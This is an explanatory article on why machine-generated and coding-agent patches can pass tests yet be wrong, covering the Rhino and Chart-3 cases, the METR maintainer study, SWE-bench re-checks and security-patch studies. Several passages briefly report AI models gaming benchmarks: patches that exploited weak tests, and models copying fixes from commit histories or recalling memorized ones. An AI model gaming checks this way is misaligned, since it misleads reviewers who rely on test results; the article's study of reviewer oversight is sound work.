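# Approving wrong machine-generated patches: how reviewers miss fixes that only pass the tests

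## How a wrong patch passes the tests

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. The first tools made small edits by trial and error until the program worked. Coding agents, language models that edit files and run programs with little supervision, now repair faults as part of ordinary software work. Both usually stop when the program passes its tests, and a person then decides whether to accept the change. A change can pass every test and still be wrong, and the reviewer may not notice the error.

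A bug is a fault in code that makes a program do something its makers did not intend, such as crash or return a wrong number. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A project's tests make up its test suite. A patch is a proposed change to the source code, and programmers usually read it as a diff, a list of the lines removed and added. On most projects, whoever writes a patch submits it as a pull request, a page where other people can read the diff, see the test results and comment. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project's main code, can then merge the patch, making it part of the program everyone gets.

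A classical program repair tool finds the lines most likely to hold the bug, generates candidate patches for them, then runs the tests on every candidate and discards the ones that fail (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, *ComPass*, 2026). GenProg, an early tool central to much of this literature, built its candidates by deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program. It favoured the candidates that passed the most tests, mutated and recombined those, and stopped when one passed every test or time ran out (Smith, Barr and colleagues, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, 2015).

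A coding agent is less mechanical. It reads the bug report, looks through the project, edits, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again, and it may write tests of its own. But the test results still help select the final patch, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 33 studies.

A patch is *plausible* if it passes all the tests available when the tool made it. A *correct* patch gives the program its intended behaviour, including on inputs that nobody tested. A plausible patch that is not correct is an *overfitting* patch. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Some overfitting patches fix the bug for the tested input but not for others. Others remove the symptom but break something that used to work. Researchers often judge correctness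 by checking whether a patch behaves like the developers' own fix, which is reasonable as long as they don't just compare the text. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches were worded differently from the developers' version.

Reviewers can also be wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong patches they approve, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct patches they turn down. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 plausible patches, of which 20 are wrong and 30 are correct. If the reviewer approves 6 of the wrong ones and turns down 3 of the correct ones, the false acceptance rate is 6/20, or 30%, and the false rejection rate is 3/30, or 10%. The share of approved patches that are wrong is a separate figure, here 6 of 33, or about 18%. It would fall if the tool made fewer wrong patches, even if the reviewer got no better.

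### One crash, two patches

Rhino is a program from the Mozilla project that runs JavaScript code, and it is itself written in Java. In 2001 a Mozilla developer, beard, in *RegExp regression (NullPointerException)*, reported that it crashed on certain regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The engineers in the discussion traced the crash to the second line of this loop:

```java
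for (int i = num; i < state.parenCount; i++)
    state.parens[i].length = 0;
state.parenCount = num;
```

One entry in `state.parens` was `null`, meaning it held no object, and Java throws an error when code tries to set the `length` of `null`.

The loop clears stale records of matched text by setting their length to zero. The engine records the text matched by each group, which is a part of the pattern in parentheses. A pattern can also contain alternatives, separated by vertical bars. A record becomes stale when the engine matches a group inside one alternative and then finds that the alternative as a whole does not match.

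Tao, Kim and colleagues, in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), used this bug, under the number Rhino-76683, in an experiment where 95 people debugged with different kinds of help. Two repair tools, GenProg and a later one called PAR, had between them produced two patches for it. One leaves the first and last lines alone and puts a null check around the line between them:

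```java
if (state != null && state.parens[i] != null) {
    state.parens[i].length = 0;
}
```

The other empties the loop:

```java
for (int i = num; i < state.parenCount; i++) {
}
state.parenCount = num;
```

The null check skips missing entries and clears the rest. The emptied loop still counts up from `num` but does nothing. Emptying it removed the line that crashed, so the crash is gone, but the stale records remain.

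Both patches pass the tests, and the test Mozilla added for this crash shows why. That test, pschwartau's *Regression test for Bugzilla bug 76683* (2001), runs three patterns against the text `abc` and expects no match each time. Without a match there are no groups to report, so the result is the same whether or not the loop wiped anything.

Emptying the loop should bring back an older bug, though this follows from reading the code, not from running the patched program. Walleij's bug report *Rhino* (2000) describes a search through some HTML that should have returned a blank for the first group but returned `p>`, left over from an alternative that had failed. The developer who took the report fixed it by adding the same loop to Mozilla's other JavaScript engine, and soon afterwards checked in a fix for Rhino too. Mozilla's wider test suite eventually gained a test for Walleij's case, but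 the repair tools probably didn't have to satisfy it, since Tao and colleagues write only that the patches passed "all the corresponding test cases".

A reviewer of the second patch sees passing tests, no crash and a tiny diff. To reject the patch, the reviewer has to ask what the deleted line was for, and the answer is in the surrounding code or a bug report from the year before, not in the diff or the new test. The reviewer then needs an input for which resetting the capture groups matters. TC39's *Add regexp tests for resetting capture groups*, a request to the committee that standardises JavaScript, gives a short example, matching `/((a)|(aa))b/` against `aab`. The engine tries `a` first, records it for the second group, finds another `a` where it needs a `b`, and moves on to `aa`, which works. The second group must then be undefined, but without the reset it is still `a`. JavaScript's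 official conformance suite did not cover this case either when the request was submitted.

This wrong patch is fairly easy to catch. Tao and colleagues suspect that deleting the whole loop body looked too simple to some of their participants, and one participant complained of a patch that "looked like it deleted the block of code". Tidiness is not much of a guide to correctness, though, because the correct patch also has a flaw. Its check that `state` is not null is useless, since the loop's first line has already read `state.parenCount` and would have crashed there if `state` were null. Another participant, apparently looking at this correct patch, called it incomplete for that reason.

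### Why the tests leave room

A test suite runs a program on a few of its possible inputs, which are usually too numerous to count. Smith and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Students in a programming course had to write a function that returns the median of three whole numbers. One student's version was nearly right, but it didn't return a sensible answer when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second, as in 8, 2, 6.

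Smith and colleagues gave GenProg this program and six tests. One of the patches it produced in effect adds a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests, the input 2, 0, 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and there the third number is the correct answer. The patch therefore passes all six tests. But it wrongly returns 8 on the input 6, 2, 8 and 2 on the input 8, 6, 2. The student's unrepaired program got both right.

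No programmer who had understood the exercise would write that rule, which is also why the same test suite can work well for people and badly for a repair tool. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues argue that a suite with limited coverage may be good enough for developers, who know the application and want the fix to be right. Developers use the tests to catch slips, but a repair tool uses them as its target and discards every candidate that fails. A reviewer therefore learns much less when a tool's patch passes.

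Wu and colleagues report an analysis by Long and Rinard of two older search-based tools, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. If the ratio were a hundred to one, a tool that took the first passing patch it found in random order would end up with a correct one about once in a hundred tries. Letting the tools consider more kinds of edit could make a correct patch harder to find, because they found more wrong ones first. A language model does not draw its candidates at random, so there is no good reason to expect the same ratio from it.

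A wrong patch can also pass tests that the agent wrote itself. If the agent misread the bug report, its tests may contain the same misreading.

Better test suites help, but *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026), a paper at the software engineering conference ICSE, argues that they can't eliminate overfitting, where a wrong patch passes the tests. Without a full specification, any test suite is only a partial check. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often overfitting happens.

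### What researchers found in 2015

GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in large programs, and other researchers had taken the figure at face value. Qi and colleagues downloaded the patches, applied them and compared the programs' output with the correct output. Of 414 patches, 304 failed at least one of the tests that GenProg had supposedly used to accept them. GenProg had accepted these patches because many test scripts, including 73 of the 78 for libtiff, an image library, checked only whether the program exited without an error code. The test harness for the PHP language also ran its checking script on the patched copy of PHP, so a patch that crashed PHP could count as a success.

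That left 110 plausible patches, and 104 of them amounted to a single deletion. Some removed a line or a block outright, and others inserted an early exit, which has the same effect. GenProg had a correct patch for 2 of the 105 defects. (By Qi and colleagues' own count, 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes in functionality and not bugs, so 105 overstates what there was to fix.)

Rhino's emptied loop fits the pattern Qi and colleagues describe. Often only one test exercised a feature, and that test failed. Removing the feature removed the failure, and no other test checked that the feature worked. In libtiff, the generated patches removed a faulty integer overflow check, which reopened an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. To support their point, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and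 correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

The researchers judged correctness themselves, but they backed each judgment that a patch was wrong with a test that exposes the fault. When they added such tests to the suites and ran GenProg again, it found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests against those, it found none.

Smith and colleagues evaluated patches with held-out tests, which neither the maker of a patch nor its reviewer has seen. They collected 998 buggy versions of six homework programs, each program with two independently made test suites. They let the repair tools use one suite and scored the patches on the other. The median patch from each of two tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, passed all of the first suite, as every patch had to, and 75.0% of the second. At least half of each tool's patches therefore failed some test that the tool had not seen. When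 a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to fix the program. Suites with better coverage led to better patches.

The students overfitted too, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools'. But the programs are tiny, with instructor's versions of 13 to 24 lines. Each held-out suite has six to ten tests, so failing one test lowers a patch's score by at least ten percentage points. Neither paper covers agents built on language models, so researchers have had to measure the overfitting rate again for those.

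### What approving a patch means

None of the tools described here has a complete record of what the program is supposed to do. Someone has to know it already or piece it together from bug reports, documentation and old changes, as with Rhino's loop, so a person makes the final decision.

A reviewer opens the pull request, reads the description and the diff, sees that the tests passed, perhaps runs the code, and clicks a button to approve the patch or ask for changes. The click records the decision but not what the reviewer checked. On some projects the reviewer then merges the patch, while on others a maintainer merges it based on someone else's approval and may never read the code.

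Approval of a machine-generated patch is useful only if it rests on more than the test results, because the tool has already ensured that the patch passes the tests. Approval should mean that someone has reason to believe the patch is also correct on untested inputs.

Developers can work carefully with patched code without asking whether the patch is correct. Qi and colleagues revisit an earlier study in which developers did maintenance tasks on code with GenProg patches as accurately as on code with human-written patches, and with less effort. The GenProg patches were wrong, but Qi and colleagues found no indication that any of the developers thought so. Because the tasks were about maintenance, it is unknown how many of the developers would have approved the patches.

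## Estimating how many test-passing patches are wrong

The share of approved patches that are wrong depends on the incoming patches as well as on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer approves every correct patch and misses half of the wrong ones. If 5 patches in 100 are wrong, the reviewer approves about 97, and two or three of those are wrong. If 50 are wrong, the reviewer approves 75, and 25 of those are wrong. In the second case, finding nothing wrong with a patch is much weaker evidence that it is correct. So it helps to have even a rough estimate of how many incoming patches are wrong before starting a review.

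It is hard to estimate how many test-passing patches are wrong, because someone has to check whether each patch is correct. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark for comparing AI systems. Its tasks are issues (bug reports or change requests) that 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. An AI agent gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. An automated grader then runs hidden tests, which the agent has not seen, and the agent "solves" the task if its patch passes them. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the rest check that nothing else broke. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks in 2024 and keep 500 that seemed fair, which became SWE-bench Verified.

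### What maintainers would merge

The most direct evidence about real reviewers is METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The four reviewed 296 pull requests from agents, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The grader had passed 265 of the patches and failed the other 31, which METR used to check the grader.

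METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, though it concedes they may have guessed. The maintainers reviewed on GitHub much as they normally would, either accepting the patch or asking for changes, and gave their main reason. The patches applied to old copies of the projects, so the maintainers had no test results. METR instead told them the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them not to penalize a patch for missing tests.

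METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers were apparently strict, or at least inconsistent, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A 34% acceptance rate therefore becomes 50%. The grader's scores needed no such correction because every human patch passes the grader.

After the adjustment, maintainer merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR also summarizes the result by saying that roughly half of the test-passing patches would not be merged, even after the adjustment. The two figures differ because the 24 points are a share of all tasks, including those where the agent's patch failed the tests. If an agent passes the grader on 50% of tasks and maintainers would merge its patch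 on 26%, the gap is 24 points, but maintainers would reject 48% of the patches that passed. "Roughly half" is the more relevant figure for reviewers, who mostly see patches that passed.

Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't resolve the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons make a patch wrong, so the rejection rate still isn't the share of wrong patches. METR charts the reasons for each model but gives no overall total in its text, though The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes it as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more functional failures among its patches. With Claude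 Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Claude models.

So the study puts the wrong share somewhere below half, but doesn't show how far below. The maintainers judged patches by reading them, so some of those they accepted may also have been wrong. The adjusted gap also varied widely between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the effect of the project can't be separated from that of the reviewer. METR adds that the agents had one attempt each and no feedback, and that better prompting would probably remove many of the quality objections.

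The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR's evidence on whether the gap closes with better models is weak. Maintainer merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than grader scores. Among only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence that the gap is changing.

In June 2026 the company Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether maintainers would merge an agent's pull request, using criteria from more than 20 open-source maintainers. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the best model on the hardest subset, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. The remaining 87% is not an estimate of how often its patches are wrong, because the subset contains only the hardest tasks and a patch can be correct without being ready to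 merge.

### Checking "solved" patches again

Researchers can run more rigorous tests on the patches to estimate how many are wrong without judging their style. The estimates depend on which tests the patches had already passed.

A reviewer of fresh work usually sees a patch that passes the project's existing tests and perhaps some that the agent wrote. Running the hidden SWE-bench tests shows how much such checks miss. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which two models repaired code against generated tests. Of the patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33%) failed the hidden ones. The models then revised their code using the results of the generated tests. Each ended up with 22 more patches that passed the generated tests, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only 8 for Claude and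 9 for GPT-4o. The failure rates rose to 25% and 36%. Both models are now old, so these rates are probably too high for current agents.

Passing the hidden tests doesn't prove a patch correct either. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches from three systems that the SWE-bench Verified grader had accepted. The grader runs only some of the developers' tests, and when the researchers ran all of them, 68 of the patches (8%) failed. A project that runs its whole suite on every pull request would catch these before anyone read them. The researchers also generated inputs on which 260 of the patches gave different results from the developers' fixes, and 215 of those patches had passed the full suite.

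A different result is not necessarily wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. If the 215 extra patches were wrong at the rate of 22 in 77, about 15% of the 877 would be wrong in total. If all the undecided ones were wrong too, the total would be about 31%. These are rough extrapolations, and Wu and colleagues warn that any extrapolation depends on how the researchers drew their sample. The most useful detail for a reviewer is that 36.4% of the certainly wrong patches were wrong because they made changes beyond what the fix required.

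In the largest re-check, *SWE-ABS* (March 2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues collected the 11,041 passing patches that the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had produced by the end of 2025. They used GPT-5 to write additional tests aimed at mistakes the original tests would miss, and 2,184 of the patches (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

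In one task, the agent had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The password goes in an environment variable, which can only hold text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert a password stored as a number to text. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

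New tests can be too strict. In 53 of the 500 tasks, Yu and colleagues found that their added tests checked for some detail of the developers' fix that the issue didn't require, and they corrected those tests. Without those 53 tasks, 1,683 patches fail, or about 15%. A fair estimate is therefore that 15 to 20% of the 2025 agents' patches that passed the hidden tests were wrong.

An older tool for adding tests, UTBoost, rejected 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or 1%. The rejection rate depends on how thoroughly the patches are tested, so a low share of wrong patches in a benchmark report may mean good patches or weak checking. Readers can't tell which unless the report describes the checking. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) reports that SWE-Bench+, a re-check of the original, less carefully selected SWE-bench, found that 31% of passing patches exploited weak tests.

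### Errors in the other direction

OpenAI's 2026 audits mostly found tests that fail correct patches, rather than tests that pass wrong ones. In the February audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious problems. In one, the tests import a function by a name the issue never mentions, so any fix that names it differently fails. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing. METR's maintainers reviewed a handful of patches that the grader had failed and found a valid one on only 1 of 27 issues. Still, some of the patches that failed the hidden tests in the experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o may have been correct.

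The same audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the developers' fix, or details of the task text, for some tasks, evidently because these were in their training data. A model that has memorized the right fix will probably write fewer wrong patches on the benchmark than on a company's private code, which it hasn't seen. If anything, then, benchmark figures underestimate the share of test-passing patches that are wrong.

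OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, in February and had withdrawn the recommendation by July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks have flaws. On 9.4% of the tasks, the most common label from human reviewers was that the tests were so thin an incomplete fix could pass. An automated review with agents put the figure at 4.1%. In SWE-ABS, agents' scores on a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks fell by an average of 16.5 points, but the two studies measured different things. OpenAI was looking for broken tasks, and a task can look sound to an engineer and still let a wrong patch through. Yu and colleagues were trying to break individual patches, and they sampled only tasks that at least one agent had passed.

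The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories rather than recalling them from memory.

### Patches for security flaws

Reviewers of security patches often have a check that most bugs don't offer, which is to run an exploit, an input that triggers the flaw. But *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that even if the exploit stops working and the tests pass, the flaw may still be reachable by another route through the code.

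*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often a patch that stops one exploit leaves the same flaw open to another. The study used 101 known security flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, all listed in the public CVE catalogue. One agent wrote an exploit, and a second agent patched the program until the exploit failed. The first agent then looked for a new way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program. A new exploit counted only if it worked when the researchers' software ran it.

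It found one in 41 of the 101 runs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. The rates for other models were 47% for GLM 5.2, 35% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 31% for GPT-5.6-luna. These models are much newer than those in METR's study, but the problem remains. The rates are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because each model attacked its own patches and a low rate might come from good patches or from a weak attacker.

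Iranmanesh and colleagues call 41% an upper bound on truly different exploits, because their software didn't check whether a new exploit was just a rewording of the old one. This hardly matters to a reviewer, since a patch that a reworded attack can get past is still bad. A longer search might also have found more exploits, as the attacker had only four rounds.

They also wrote exploits by hand and kept them from the agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 patched each of the 101 flaws once from a description, without seeing an exploit, and 65 of its patches blocked every held-out exploit that the official fix blocks. The full process of attack and repair produced accepted patches for 98 flaws, and 76 of them met the same standard. The other 22, about 22%, failed to block at least one exploit that the official fix blocks. Older repair tools did worse. LoopRepair, running on the same model, accepted 30 patches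 for 40 flaws because each one stopped a single crashing input, and roughly two in three of those left a known attack open.

Human fixes can be incomplete too. The official fix for 40 of the 101 flaws left a gap that the researchers could exploit. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix. The Java library plexus-utils, for example, unpacks archives into a folder, and a malicious archive could write files outside it. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path begins with the folder's path. But if the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` also passes, because its path begins with the same characters. The second fix, in 2025, added the missing slash after the folder's path. Since people make this mistake, reviewers should expect machines to make it too.

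*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports that 24.8% of the security patches written by language models were fully correct, 51.4% failed on both security and function, and 10.3% kept the program working but left the flaw exploitable. Ordinary tests of function would stop most of the failures, but about 29% of the patches that kept the program working (10.3 of every 35.1) were still insecure. The benchmark *VulnRepairEval* (2025) reports a success rate of 21.7% for the best of twelve models on 23 Python flaws, but that rate covers all attempts, so it does not mean that 78% of test-passing patches are wrong.

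### From the incoming share to the approved share

None of these numbers transfers directly to another project. Among ordinary bug fixes by 2025 agents that passed hidden tests, roughly 15 to 20% were still wrong. Reviewers of new patches don't have those tests, and the share of wrong patches would have been higher without them. Among security patches that had blocked an exploit, the share was closer to 30 to 45%. Until a team has its own figures, 30% is a defensible starting guess for both kinds of patch, though it may well be too high for the newest agents on easy bugs.

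The next step is to work out what review does to that share. Let *w* be the share of incoming patches that are wrong, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. The share of approved patches that are wrong is

wa / (wa + (1 − w)(1 − r))

The numerator is the wrong patches that the reviewer approves, and the denominator adds the correct ones that the reviewer approves. With *w* = 0.3, *a* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, 100 incoming patches contain 30 wrong ones, of which the reviewer approves 15, and 70 correct ones, of which the reviewer approves 63. So 15 of the 78 approved patches are wrong, or about 19%. The value of 0.5 for *a* is only illustrative. In experiments with reviewers, *a* varied with the patches and with what the reviewers could check.

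The table shows the wrong share among approved patches for other values, with *r* fixed at 0.1.

| Wrong share coming in (*w*) | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 27.6% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 25.0% | 35.7% | 47.1% |

Stricter review doesn't by itself lower the share of approved patches that are wrong. That share falls only to the extent that the reviewer can tell wrong patches from correct ones. If 30% of the patches are wrong and the reviewer approves half of those, rejecting 10% of the correct patches makes the wrong share of approved patches 19%, while rejecting 30% of the correct patches makes it 23%. A reviewer who approves half of all patches, right or wrong, leaves the share at 30%.

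Whether a team should work on *w* or *a* depends on where it starts. Differentiating the formula shows that lowering *w* by a percentage point reduces the share of approved patches that are wrong by *a* / (*w*(1 − *w*)) times as much as lowering *a* by a point. Since *w*(1 − *w*) is never more than 0.25, lowering *w* always helps more when reviewers miss over a quarter of the wrong patches. From the starting point of 19%, cutting *w* from 0.3 to 0.2 brings the share down to 12%, while cutting *a* from 0.5 to 0.4 brings it only to 16%. Lowering *a* helps more when reviewers are good but many of the patches are wrong. At *w* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1, the share is 10%. Cutting *a* by five points brings it to 5.3%, while cutting *w* by five points brings it only to 8.3%.

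When few patches are wrong, neither makes much difference to the percentage. At *w* = 0.05, under 5% of approved patches are wrong even if reviewers miss 80% of the wrong ones. But a company that reviews 1,000 patches with *w* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.5 will still merge about 25 wrong ones.

The formula also treats *w* and *a* as independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose a team adds tests that remove 15 of the 30 wrong patches before review, and these are the same 15 that the reviewer would have caught. Then *w* falls from 30% to about 18%, but the reviewer now approves every remaining wrong patch, and 15 of the 78 approved patches are wrong, just as before. The new tests save the reviewer some time, but tests lower the share of wrong patches among those merged only if they catch mistakes that the reviewer would have missed.

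## Judging a patch by reading it

To find out what reviewers miss, researchers can show people patches and ask only whether each one is correct. Scoring those verdicts requires knowing the right answers, and in most collections of machine-generated patches, the answers come from people who read the patches earlier. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026), a study of tools that flag overfitting patches, still recommends that human experts do the labelling where possible. With most collections, then, researchers are checking one group's reading of the patches against another's.

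### Thirty-five developers and 189 patches

In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), Le, Bao and colleagues recruited 35 professional developers, nearly all from two software companies, with an average of three and a half years' experience. The developers judged 189 patches that eight repair tools had made for bugs in 13 Java projects, and five developers judged each patch. They were given the fix the project had adopted, the source files, the failing tests and the tests' output. They answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether the machine patch and the project's fix were semantically equivalent, meaning that the program behaves the same way with either.

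All five developers gave the same answer on 118 patches (62.4%). On another 37, they differed only because some answered "I don't know". On the remaining 34 (18%), at least one developer called the patch correct and at least one called it wrong.

| How the five developers voted | Verdict: wrong | Verdict: correct |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 95 | 23 |
| Some answered "I don't know", the rest agreed | 37 | 0 |
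| A majority, with at least one vote the other way | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 152 | 35 |

Two patches had no majority.

Developers disagreed more often about correct patches than about wrong ones. At least one developer voted against the majority on 12 of the 35 correct patches (34%) and 20 of the 152 wrong ones (13%). A reader has to rule out every flaw to call a patch correct, but needs to find only one to show that it is wrong.

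The counts also give a rough error rate for a developer working alone. Each majority had at most two dissenting votes, so the 20 contested wrong patches drew between 20 and 40 "correct" votes, out of 760 votes on all the wrong patches. A single developer therefore approved about 3 to 5% of the patches that the majority called wrong and, by the same calculation, rejected 7 to 14% of those the majority called correct.

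Those would be very good rates for a reviewer, but a reviewer of a new patch doesn't have the correct fix to compare it with. Other studies of patch judging share this limitation. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) had 27 undergraduates check machine patches and also gave them the developers' fixes.

### What agreement is worth

Developers would sometimes agree by chance, especially when most of the patches are wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Pairs of developers in the study averaged 0.69, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. The developers also spent longer on the patches they disagreed about, which suggests they were trying to judge them correctly. So the verdicts weren't arbitrary, and a different set of developers would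 probably have reached similar ones.

Five people who read the same diff can all overlook the same input. Wu and colleagues add that the developers didn't maintain these projects, so their consensus can't establish what the programs were meant to do.

As their one check that didn't depend on reading, Le and colleagues ran two tools that generate tests from the developers' fix. The tests showed that 51 of the patches behaved differently from that fix, and the majority had called all 51 wrong. This is good evidence that the developers recognised many wrong patches, but weak evidence about the 35 that they called correct. The tests found no difference in any of those 35, though they also found none in two thirds of the patches that the majority called wrong.

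The makers of the repair tools had labelled the same patches earlier, and their labels matched the majority's on 166 of 187 (88.8%). Of the other 21, the makers had left 9 undecided, called 10 correct that the majority called wrong, and called 2 wrong that the majority called correct.

Judged by the majority's verdicts, the makers' false acceptance rate was 10 in 152, or about 7%. But because most of the incoming patches were wrong, those 10 made up 23% of the 43 patches the makers approved.

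The makers had an interest in calling their own patches correct, but they probably weren't lenient, or at least these numbers don't show it. They accepted ten wrong patches and rejected two correct ones, but there were four times as many wrong patches as correct ones. The error rates were therefore similar, at about 7% for wrong patches and 6% (2 of 35) for correct ones.

### One patch, four verdicts

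Chart-3 is a bug in JFreeChart, a Java library for drawing charts. It belongs to Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that researchers use to compare repair tools. The program can copy part of a time series, a list of dated values. It starts by duplicating the whole series, which includes a record of the smallest and largest values, and then replaces the data with the part that the user wanted. The old smallest and largest values stay behind. The developers' fix clears them:

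```java
copy.minY = Double.NaN;
copy.maxY = Double.NaN;
```

Three repair tools, Arja, DeepRepair and jGenProg, all found a different patch. They added one line to the method that adds an item to a series:

```java
findBoundsByIteration();
```

Judging by its name, this method recalculates the smallest and largest values by going through the items. The copy presumably gets its items through the same method, so its stale values disappear too. The patch also makes the program repeat this work every time anyone adds an item to any series, which could be slow for a long one. A maintainer might reject the patch for that reason even if it always gives the right result.

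Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) report in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* that the people who judged this patch disagreed about it. Arja's makers called it correct, DeepRepair's makers and the developers in Le and colleagues' study called it overfitting, and jGenProg's makers couldn't decide. Ye and colleagues then discussed the patch by email with the makers of DeepRepair and jGenProg, and they all agreed that it was correct.

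Even that may not settle whether the patch is correct. Le and colleagues report a GenProg patch for Chart-3, apparently the same one, that gave a different result from the developers' fix on a generated test. Ye and colleagues ran a much larger set of generated tests and found no problem with Chart-3. The different result may come from an input that would matter to a user or from one that makes no sense, and the right label depends on which.

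Reviewers leave many patches undecided. For *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), researchers read 84 patches and judged 11 correct and 61 wrong. They left the other 12, one in seven, undecided because they didn't know the programs well enough. According to *Decided or Open?* (2026), no known evaluation of repair tools reports whether its ranking depends on undecided patches.

### Ten patches that experts wrongly approved

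Ye and colleagues collected 257 patches that the makers of 14 tools had called correct fixes for Defects4J bugs. Apart from formatting and comments, 160 were identical to the developers' fix. The makers had judged the other 97 equivalent to it, but 16 of those failed generated tests. Ye and colleagues investigated each case and concluded that 10 patches were wrong and the other 6 failures were false alarms. They sent the failing tests to the people who had made the original judgments, who agreed that all 10 patches were wrong.

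At least 10% of the patches that experts had judged equivalent to the correct fix were wrong. These experts knew a great deal about overfitting, could compare each patch with the correct fix, and were under no pressure to ship the code. The errors were spread across 6 of the 14 tools. Five researchers replied that they had overlooked the relevant inputs or not thought about them enough.

Two of the ten patches are for Lang-43, a bug in a Java utility library that reads text patterns. The developers fixed it by adding the second line here:

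```java
if (escapingOn && c[start] == QUOTE) {
    next(pos);
```

A tool called CapGen produced three patches that add the same call, which moves the program's reading position on by one character. One patch puts the call where the developers did. The other two put it one and two lines earlier, before the `if`, so the program moves on whether or not it has found a quotation mark. CapGen's makers called all three correct, but on ten generated inputs the two misplaced versions ran out of memory.

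Ye and colleagues conclude that a reader is unlikely to discover a memory error from the source code alone. They are probably right, but a reader can spot the faulty patch without foreseeing that error, by noticing that the call is now outside the condition and asking what happens when the condition is false.

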